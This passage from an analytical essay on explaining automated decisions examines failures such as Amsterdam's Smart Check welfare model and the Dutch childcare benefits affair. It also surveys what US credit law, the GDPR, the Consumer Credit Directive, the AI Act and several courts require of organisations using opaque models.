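Parents could see the demands they received but not how many others had received the same. In 2017, the national ombudsman reported on complaints from more than 200 families. A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament then spent years establishing the scale of the affair, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

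Stapp's grid reserves error analysis for complex algorithms, but Michigan needed it for its rule-based system at least as much as any user of boosted trees, because most of the people whose cases the state reviewed had been wrongly accused.

### An interpretable model in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures. Its Smart Check system was meant to flag welfare applications for investigation, so that the city could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. The city chose a 15-input Explainable Boosting Machine, the additive model that did well in the benchmarks. An application with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

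Amsterdam trained its welfare fraud model on past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out two weaknesses in these data. Caseworkers had applied the label "investigation worthy" subjectively, and they had given it to more than half of the training cases, whereas the existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of benefit recipients.

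Before relying on the model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrong selections. Converting Lighthouse Reports' percentages for the original model to groups of 1,000 applicants shows that the size and even the direction of a bias depend on the measure:

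| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged, per 1,000 | 346 | 530 |
| Applicants wrongly flagged, per 1,000 | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom the model flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, those who were not Dutch were much more likely to face an investigation than those who were, but flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong. Both can be true because caseworkers had judged about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applicants in these data worth investigating, compared with 47 per cent of the Dutch. When these rates differ, reducing the gap on one measure generally widens it on another. The rates may reflect caseworkers' prejudices, so the table cannot show how many applicants in each group had really made a mistake.

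Amsterdam chose to equalise the number of people wrongly flagged per 1,000 across groups, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It retrained the model with different weights on past cases, for example giving more weight to non-Western applicants whom caseworkers had cleared and less to those judged worth investigating. In the next test, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

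From June to August 2023 the city used the retrained model on all incoming applications. The bias had reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones and women 22 per cent more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the chance of each one finding something barely changed. The city shelved the project in late November.

A higher threshold would probably have reduced the number of investigations, since the model had learned from data in which over half the cases were suspect. Lighthouse Reports found the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Chance may partly explain it, since three months of applications contain fairly few people from each group. The pilot also had no comparison group, because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening.

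The curves of an additive model can show which facts raise a score, but not which groups those facts are most common in. Smart Check did not use nationality or gender as inputs. The city found the bias by comparing flags with investigators' conclusions for each group. A council of welfare recipients had also sharply criticised the project, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*. The pilot continued despite their criticism and was stopped because of its results.

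The interpretable model proved no better than the caseworkers, but the city discovered this within six months of starting the pilot because it had planned to measure the results. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency said that it had never audited its model for bias. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) describe how journalists tested the Rotterdam model instead, using information they had requested from the city to run it on anonymised data about residents.

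Outside checks were limited even in Amsterdam, where the city cooperated with journalists. Privacy law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them totals. It also could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

### The reasons lenders give

US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises many US lenders, examined how car lenders chose those reasons when a model had produced the score. Some of the models had more than 1,000 inputs. According to the CFPB's *Supervisory Highlights* (2025), the lenders had not checked that their methods for selecting reasons were accurate. Examiners told them to test the methods.

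This finding means that the lenders could not have known whether their stated reasons were true, though it does not establish that the reasons were false. Refused applicants could not have known either, since only someone with access to the model can test a stated reason, so errors of this kind are unlikely to produce complaints.

The examiners also reviewed credit card lenders and found worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white applicants. They used free, publicly available software to search for alternatives to the lenders' models, keeping the same learning algorithm and credit strategy. For most of the models, they found alternatives that appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The search made practical use of the fact that many models can be equally accurate. The lenders had not searched adequately for such models themselves.

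The CFPB does not name the lenders or state how large the disparities were, and it may use the plural even when describing a single institution. The report is therefore good evidence that these faults occur in regulated lending, but not of how common they are.

### Harms that witnesses describe

The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) brings together complaints that might otherwise remain isolated, drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten evidence sessions. Witnesses described systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and cameras that recognise people's faces in public without their consent.

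Testimony can reveal a harm that no operator has measured, but it does not provide an error rate. To know how often the workplace systems were wrong, someone would have to investigate samples of both flagged and unflagged workers.

The committee also found that people are often unaware that AI is being used in ways that affect them, which makes complaints a weaker safeguard. A worker who receives a disciplinary letter may dispute the allegations without knowing that software selected her, so she has no reason to ask whether it wrongly selected others too.

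### Which failures become known

The table shows how long each discovery took. Where an operator or researcher has not published a starting date, the time runs from the earliest date available.

| System | Complexity | How the errors came to light | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic's sepsis model, version 1 | Logistic regression, kept secret | A hospital's researchers compared scores with cases of sepsis | About 3 years |
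| US health-risk score | Proprietary | Researchers compared scores with illness instead of cost | About 6 years after the earliest records studied |
| Michigan's MiDAS | Written rules | Complaints and appeals, then audits and a state review | Under 2 years to public complaints, about 3 to the 93 per cent figure |
| Dutch childcare benefits | A simple repayment rule, plus a learned model that selected claims | Complaints, then an ombudsman, journalists and parliament | Several years |
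| Amsterdam's Smart Check | Additive model with 15 inputs | The city compared flags with investigators' conclusions | Before live use for the first bias, under 6 months for the rest |
| US car lenders' refusal reasons | Models with up to 1,000 inputs or more | Examiners inspected the lenders' methods | Not published |

No explanation given to an affected person exposed the fault in any of these cases. This is weak evidence against explanations, because most of these people received a poor one or none. The Australian welfare debts are evidence in favor of explanations, because people could contest the debts once they knew the rule.

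Errors that developers find by inspecting a model are also missing from the table. A developer who notices a strange curve usually corrects it before anyone is harmed, so the mistake never becomes news. The pneumonia model is an exception because Caruana and colleagues published what they found.

Known failures are limited to those somebody detected, so they may overrepresent errors that victims can recognise. Suppose that 100 systems have serious faults, and that victims can recognise the error in half of them, as people falsely accused of fraud can, but not in the rest, as when a sepsis model overlooks a patient. If outsiders discover 80 per cent of the recognisable faults and 10 per cent of the others, 45 become known, 40 of them recognisable. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that victims can recognise nearly nine faults in ten, when the true share is half.

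The same bias probably affects comparisons between simple and complex systems. A written rule is easier to prove wrong than a model with 1,000 inputs, so simple systems may be over-represented among known failures. The Michigan case shows that a simple system can do great harm, but the table cannot establish whether simple systems fail more or less often than complex ones. The table also includes no language models, so it offers little guidance on how people would discover errors in one that assessed benefit claims or job applications.

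To estimate failure rates, examiners would have to choose systems at random, regardless of complaints, and publish the results for both passes and failures. The CFPB's examinations come closest to this, but its report does not give the number of lenders examined.

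## What statutes, regulators and courts have required

New and Castro warned in 2018 that requiring explanations would in effect require worse AI. By then, US law had required lenders to give reasons for refusing loans for about four decades, and the EU has since added duties. These laws show what a lender has to tell an applicant, and whether it can do so with a model nobody can understand.

### Specific reasons for refused credit

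The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days to notify the applicant. The lender must name the principal reasons and cannot merely say that the applicant failed to reach a passing score or meet its internal standards. According to the official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

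The commentary describes two ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors on which she falls furthest short. These invented figures show that the two methods can disagree:

| Factor | Her points | Average at or just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
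|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 |
| Debts | 25 | 32 | 36 |

Income is her main problem under the first method, with a shortfall of 15 points against 7 for debts. Debts are her main problem under the second, with a shortfall of 11 points against 10 for income. The lender would probably name both here, but with 1,000 inputs, the lender's choice of method could determine which four reasons she sees.

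A lender does not have to tell an applicant how or why a factor counted against them. But it must state its actual reason for refusing a loan, even if the applicant can't see what that reason has to do with repayment. For example, a bank that refused people for applying at night would have to give the time of application as the reason, but would not have to explain why it counted against them.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB said that not understanding a complex model was no defence for a lender that failed to give specific reasons for a decision. Lenders using post-hoc explanations also had to be able to check that those explanations were accurate, which might be impossible for some models. In a second circular, in 2023, the CFPB told lenders not to pick the closest reason on a sample form if it did not reflect the real one. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where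 she shopped would probably have to say more than "purchasing history".

The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The withdrawal removed its published reading of the law, but the statute and the regulation still require specific reasons and contain no exception for complex models. In practice, a lender can always produce four reasons, but it is harder to show that they are the right ones, and the car lenders the CFPB examined had not done so.

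Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, extends duties to explain individual decisions well beyond credit. An employer could avoid these duties by returning to purely human screening, the loophole that New and Castro warned about. Creditors cannot avoid their duty to explain under the US credit statute in this way.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The leading European judgment on explanations is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, referred to as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The judgment describes how hard it was for her to find out why.

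Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK this information. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more. It had sent her a score and said it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. In October 2019 a federal court ruled that the information it had given her was not enough.

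The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, then decided that the agency had done its duty, although it had supplied nothing more. CK challenged the city's decision. The Vienna court that heard her case noticed that the information she had received appeared to be false, since it showed her to have very good credit. The court appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose at least:

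- the personal data about CK that it had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had given her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data earned the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK. With the formula and her values, CK could have redone the calculation of her score. With the list, she could have roughly checked procedural regularity.

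The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required. In February 2025, more than five years after the federal court's ruling, the judges held that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. They reasoned that Article 15 is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision, which they cannot do properly without understanding the reasons for it.

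Under the judgment, a company cannot meet its duty to explain by providing only a complex formula or a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The explanation must allow the person to understand which of her data the system used. The company still has this duty when the system is complex. For a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient for the company to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

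This last option amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and a bank can provide one even if its model has a thousand boosted trees. The bank can run the model on a few altered versions of the applicant's file and report the results, because the judges did not ask for the smallest possible change, which can be very hard to compute. Such an answer may not help the applicant win an appeal, because counterfactuals often fail to reveal what went wrong. It would also leave out any data that the bank did not vary, so a careful bank would add a list of all the data the model used.

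The words "actually applied" are harder for attributions to satisfy. If a LIME explanation fits the model poorly, it describes a procedure that the bank did not follow. But the judges set no minimum level of fidelity and did not require enough detail for CK to verify the explanation herself. A separate part of Article 15 gives her access to her data so that she can check them for errors. If the agency had used a different profile from the one it showed her, she was entitled to see the real one and to have the difference explained.

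### When an explanation would reveal a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a company's business secrets. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a country cannot settle the question in advance like this. When a company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, the procedure is as follows:

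1. The company gives the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court.
2. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interests against those of the company and of any third parties in this particular case.
3. It decides how much the applicant may see.

The data subject should still receive some information. The GDPR also binds the authority's staff to professional secrecy during and after their employment.

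This largely addresses New and Castro's worry that competitors would copy a disclosed model, because the company discloses its secrets only to an official body. It resembles the last step of Kroll and colleagues' cryptographic scheme, in which a court can open the bank's sealed records. But the authority needs enough expertise to judge what it receives, and the Vienna court had to hire an expert. Another limit is that few people will go to court for years over a contract worth €10 a month.

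National courts had often required less in earlier rulings. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, summarises cases in which courts held that people were not entitled to enough information to recalculate their scores. An appeal court in Amsterdam required only the overall weights of the factors, not their effect in the individual case, and Austria's federal administrative court took a similar position. These rulings are harder to defend since the 2025 judgment, under which the right covers the result as well as the workings of the system, because overall weights would not explain why CK failed.

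### Consumer loans since November 2026

The GDPR right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice widened that scope in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that a credit score counts as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The right still does not cover decisions in which a loan officer makes an independent judgement.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, whose rules have applied since 20 November 2026, goes further. Under Article 18(8), as Górski explains, applicants have rights whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. They can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. They can also give their point of view and ask the lender to review the decision.

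If a bank in the EU adopted Buijsman's insurance arrangement, loan officers would decide every case its model did not approve. The GDPR right probably would not cover the officers' refusals, because a person made them, but the directive probably would, because the model assessed every applicant first.

The directive also restricts what a lender may consider, because the assessment must be based on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. A rule against people who apply at three in the morning would be hard to justify under that requirement, even if it predicted default well. The directive might therefore stop the bank from using such a rule, while US credit law would require the bank to disclose it.

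The meaning of "logic" in the directive remains unclear. Górski lists readings that range from a bare statement that the lender used AI to the full set of formulas, and suggests looking to the GDPR because its wording is very similar. If courts follow the GDPR, the 2025 judgment rules out both extremes.

### Whether Article 86 already applies

The EU's AI Act has its own right to an explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, an organisation that bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system must, on request, give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

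In *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry, Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) describe the right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act as the only true individual right in the Act. The European Parliament added it late in the negotiations. It covers systems that screen job applicants, mark exams, assess benefit claims, score credit or set priorities for emergency patients. Wendehorst and Dorffner argue that it reaches further than the GDPR, to any use of a system that could materially influence the result.

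In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems. Whether it also postponed Article 86 depends on the wording of three other provisions.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Article 113 sets that date for the Act as a whole, apart from listed exceptions, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. One exception delays Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which is not on the list. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) also notes that the delay is limited to Chapter III.

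But Article 86 concerns only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies them, has been postponed. Article 86 arguably doesn't need Article 6 to identify these systems, because it refers directly to the annex that lists them. However, Wendehorst and Dorffner, writing before the amendment, report that most commentators read the two articles together.

Article 111(2) is harder to get around. As amended by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), it exempts operators of high-risk systems that entered use before the postponed rules apply in December 2027, unless the systems' design changes significantly from that date. The exemption therefore covers the operators of every high-risk system in use in December 2026, so Article 86 is in force but gives almost nobody a usable right yet. A court could read these provisions differently, but the text leaves little room for that.

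If an employer keeps its present screening software without significant changes, the people it rejects may never gain this right. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not they are changed.

The delay matters little to refused loan applicants. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and Górski concludes that the Consumer Credit Directive therefore applies instead in credit scoring. The delay matters more to someone rejected by an employer or benefits agency after a person has looked at a model's recommendation, because the GDPR right may not cover that decision.

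### Limits on the model itself

These duties all let an organisation choose its model and then require it to explain the result. France's Constitutional Council went further in June 2018. It upheld a law allowing public authorities to make some decisions about individuals by algorithm alone, but only because the authority must be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case.

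The Council concluded that an authority cannot rely solely on an algorithm that may revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. It also noted that an authority cannot decide by algorithm alone if it would have to keep the algorithm's operating principles secret.

The decision allows some machine learning, although it is sometimes described as a ban. An agency can train boosted trees on past cases, test and approve them, and then leave them unchanged, because such a model does not revise its own rules. The agency would still have to explain in detail how the model treated each person, which demands more than a single counterfactual. The decision does not bind private banks.

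Secrecy was the central issue in a US lawsuit brought by a teachers' union against Houston's school district. The district used a statistical model to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and it used low scores as a reason to dismiss teachers. A private company owned the model and kept its workings secret. The union argued, among other things, that teachers had no way to check their scores.

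In May 2017 a federal judge allowed that claim to go to trial. Constitutional due process entitles public employees to a fair chance to contest a dismissal, and a teacher could not find out whether a wrong figure or a coding mistake had lowered her score. The district admitted that correcting one score meant rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. The judge accepted that the company could keep its secrets, but said that if this secrecy made fair dismissals impossible, the remedy was for the district to stop basing dismissals on the scores.

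The same judge rejected the teachers' claim that the scores were too inaccurate to use. Under the lenient test that applied, a public body may use a crude measure if it has some rational connection to a legitimate aim. The teachers therefore had a better legal argument that they could not check the scores than that the scores were often wrong. The parties settled later that year, and the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers while the scores remained unverifiable. The case never reached a final judgment, so it has limited authority as precedent.

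### Duties to state accuracy and confidence

Stapp suggested that for complex models, confidence measures and error analysis might substitute for explanations. Several laws and guidelines require similar information, but mostly for the organisation that uses a model, not for the person it affects.

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. The developer's instructions for use must state that level and how it was measured. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe how well a system works for particular groups. Both articles have been postponed and will apply to credit, hiring and benefits systems from December 2027.

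An opaque model can meet the accuracy requirement. But as Epic's first sepsis model showed, requiring a developer to publish an accuracy figure helps hospitals only if they also know what the developer counted as a case.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) came closer to requiring confidence measures in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Three of the principles are that a system should provide explanations, that recipients should be able to understand them, and that they should accurately reflect what the system did. The fourth, "knowledge limits", is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when its confidence in its output is high enough. In NIST's example, a system that identifies birds should report that it found no bird in a picture of an apple, and should decline to answer if a picture is too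 blurred. The principles are voluntary, and NIST treats knowledge limits as a supplement to explanations.

Bank supervisors have concentrated on checks by people who did not build the model. The US Federal Reserve asked banks in its 2011 guidance to have informed, independent staff challenge each model and to compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Canada's banking regulator will expect institutions to match their controls to the risk of each model, including AI models, under a guideline that takes effect in May 2027. These rules primarily protect the bank and give applicants no right to see the results of these checks.

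In 2024, medical device regulators in the United States, Canada and Britain jointly published transparency principles for devices that use machine learning. They want users to know a device's intended use, performance and limitations and, "when available", the logic behind its output. With that qualifier, the regulators accept that some devices will be opaque. This fits the surveys in which people put accuracy ahead of explanation more in medicine than in lending.

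### Fines and penalties

A right to an explanation achieves little if companies can ignore it, as Dun & Bradstreet Austria did for years. Some authorities have penalized companies that withhold explanations. In May 2023, Berlin's data protection authority fined a bank €300,000 over a single credit card application. The bank's algorithm had rejected the application of a man with a regular high income and a good credit score. When he asked why, the bank described its scoring procedure in general terms but would not say what had counted against him.

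Later that year a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 because it had not complied with an earlier order to explain its automated dismissal of two drivers. Neither company had to replace its system. Both cases concerned a refusal to give reasons. False reasons would be much harder for outsiders to detect.

The Berlin fine is large compared with the profit on a credit card, so it gives banks a reason to answer such requests. Without legal pressure, many might not. Górski cites research suggesting that organisations have much less motivation to explain their systems when no law requires it. In one survey of AI used in legal work, effectiveness mattered more than explanation. These findings are evidence against New and Castro's expectation that incentives alone would be enough, at least where the person who needs the explanation does not pay for the system.

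### Legal reasons instead of technical ones

Górski, who has developed explanation systems, thinks the law should require something different. In his view, methods such as SHAP and LIME meet the needs of developers, but an applicant who hears that her age contributed 40 per cent to a refusal learns nothing she can use. A bank that passes on such figures complies with the law only on paper, which he calls a "regulatory fiction".

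Górski bases his alternative on a distinction between how someone reaches a conclusion and how they justify it. A judge has to state the facts, the relevant rules and an argument that connects them, but is not expected to describe the brain activity or passing mood that led to the verdict. A judge who relies on an expert must also do more than report that the expert gave an opinion. He argues that a bank should likewise set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and show how they justify the refusal, rather than point to a score.

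Experience with users supports part of this. Lawyers shown passages that an AI system had marked as important were unsure how to interpret them, and the finance professionals whom Evite and colleagues interviewed had similar trouble with SHAP plots. A justification would also help with rules that are readable but make no sense, because the bank would have to argue that the hour at which someone applied is a good reason to refuse a loan.

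The comparison with judges has a weakness, because a judge's stated reasons limit the verdict. An appeal court can overturn a verdict that those reasons do not support. A bank, by contrast, could let its model refuse an applicant because of the hour at which she applied, then write a sound justification based on her debts. If other people with the same debts got loans, the justification would misstate why she was refused. US law requires the actual reasons, and the GDPR requires the procedure actually applied, so the justification would satisfy neither. A bank that adopted Górski's proposal would still have to check its arguments against the model.

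One proposal is that language models could write the justifications, with a layer of logical rules to guard against invented facts. That makes checking those justifications more important, because people in experiments often relied more on fluent explanations without getting better at spotting wrong advice.

Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, in *How should AI decisions be explained?* (2024), compared explanation methods with the requirements of several areas of European law, including data protection and product liability, and found that each area required explanations with different properties. Existing methods did not fully meet the requirements of any area, mainly because they could not show whether an explanation was correct or how certain it was.

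### What businesses object to

Companies have resisted these duties mainly by citing secrecy and cost. When Dun & Bradstreet Austria cited secrecy, the Court of Justice set out a procedure for protecting secrets rather than granting an exemption.

Legislators found cost more persuasive. In its amending regulation, the European Union attributed the heavier than expected burden of compliance mainly to the late arrival of both the technical standards for compliance and the national supervisory bodies. By March 2026 only eight national contact points for the Act had been listed, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026), although the deadline had passed the previous August. These are good reasons for a delay, since a company can hardly follow standards that do not exist, but they are not evidence that complex models cannot be explained, and the regulation does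 not present them as such.

The European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in August 2026, according to White & Case.

The objection that explanations reduce accuracy has had little influence on the duties to explain individual decisions, probably because those duties don't dictate which model to use. A lender can keep using boosted trees as long as it can truthfully state which factors counted against an applicant. Górski cites research in which banks tended to choose simpler models that were accurate enough, but no law described here requires a private lender to do so.

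### Which duties an opaque model can meet

The law often treats a model that is too complex to follow differently from one that its owner keeps secret.

| Duty | What the organisation must supply | Can an opaque model comply? |
|---|---|---|
| US credit law | The specific, principal reasons for a refusal | Yes, if the lender can show that its method finds the actual reasons |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | An explanation of a consequential decision that technology materially influenced | Probably, since the duty concerns the decision and not the type of model |
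| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied, in intelligible form | Yes; counterfactuals may be enough, and an authority or court weighs claims of secrecy |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | The logic of the assessment and its effect on the decision, plus a review on request | Probably, on the same basis as under the GDPR |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Yes, though few people can use the right before December 2027 |
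| French decisions made by algorithm alone | A detailed, intelligible account of how the algorithm treated the person | Not if it is secret or revises its own rules unchecked; difficult if it is very complex |
| US due process, as applied in Houston | A fair chance for a public employee to check the score behind a dismissal | Not if secrecy prevents the check; the ruling did not decide the case of a complex but open model |
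| AI Act, Articles 13 and 15, from December 2027 | Accuracy figures, and output that users can interpret | Yes for accuracy; less certain for interpretation |
| NIST's knowledge limits (voluntary) | A refusal to answer outside the system's design or below a set confidence | Yes, if its confidence measure is sound |
| Canadian guideline on bank models, from May 2027 | Controls that match the model's risk | Yes, with closer checks |
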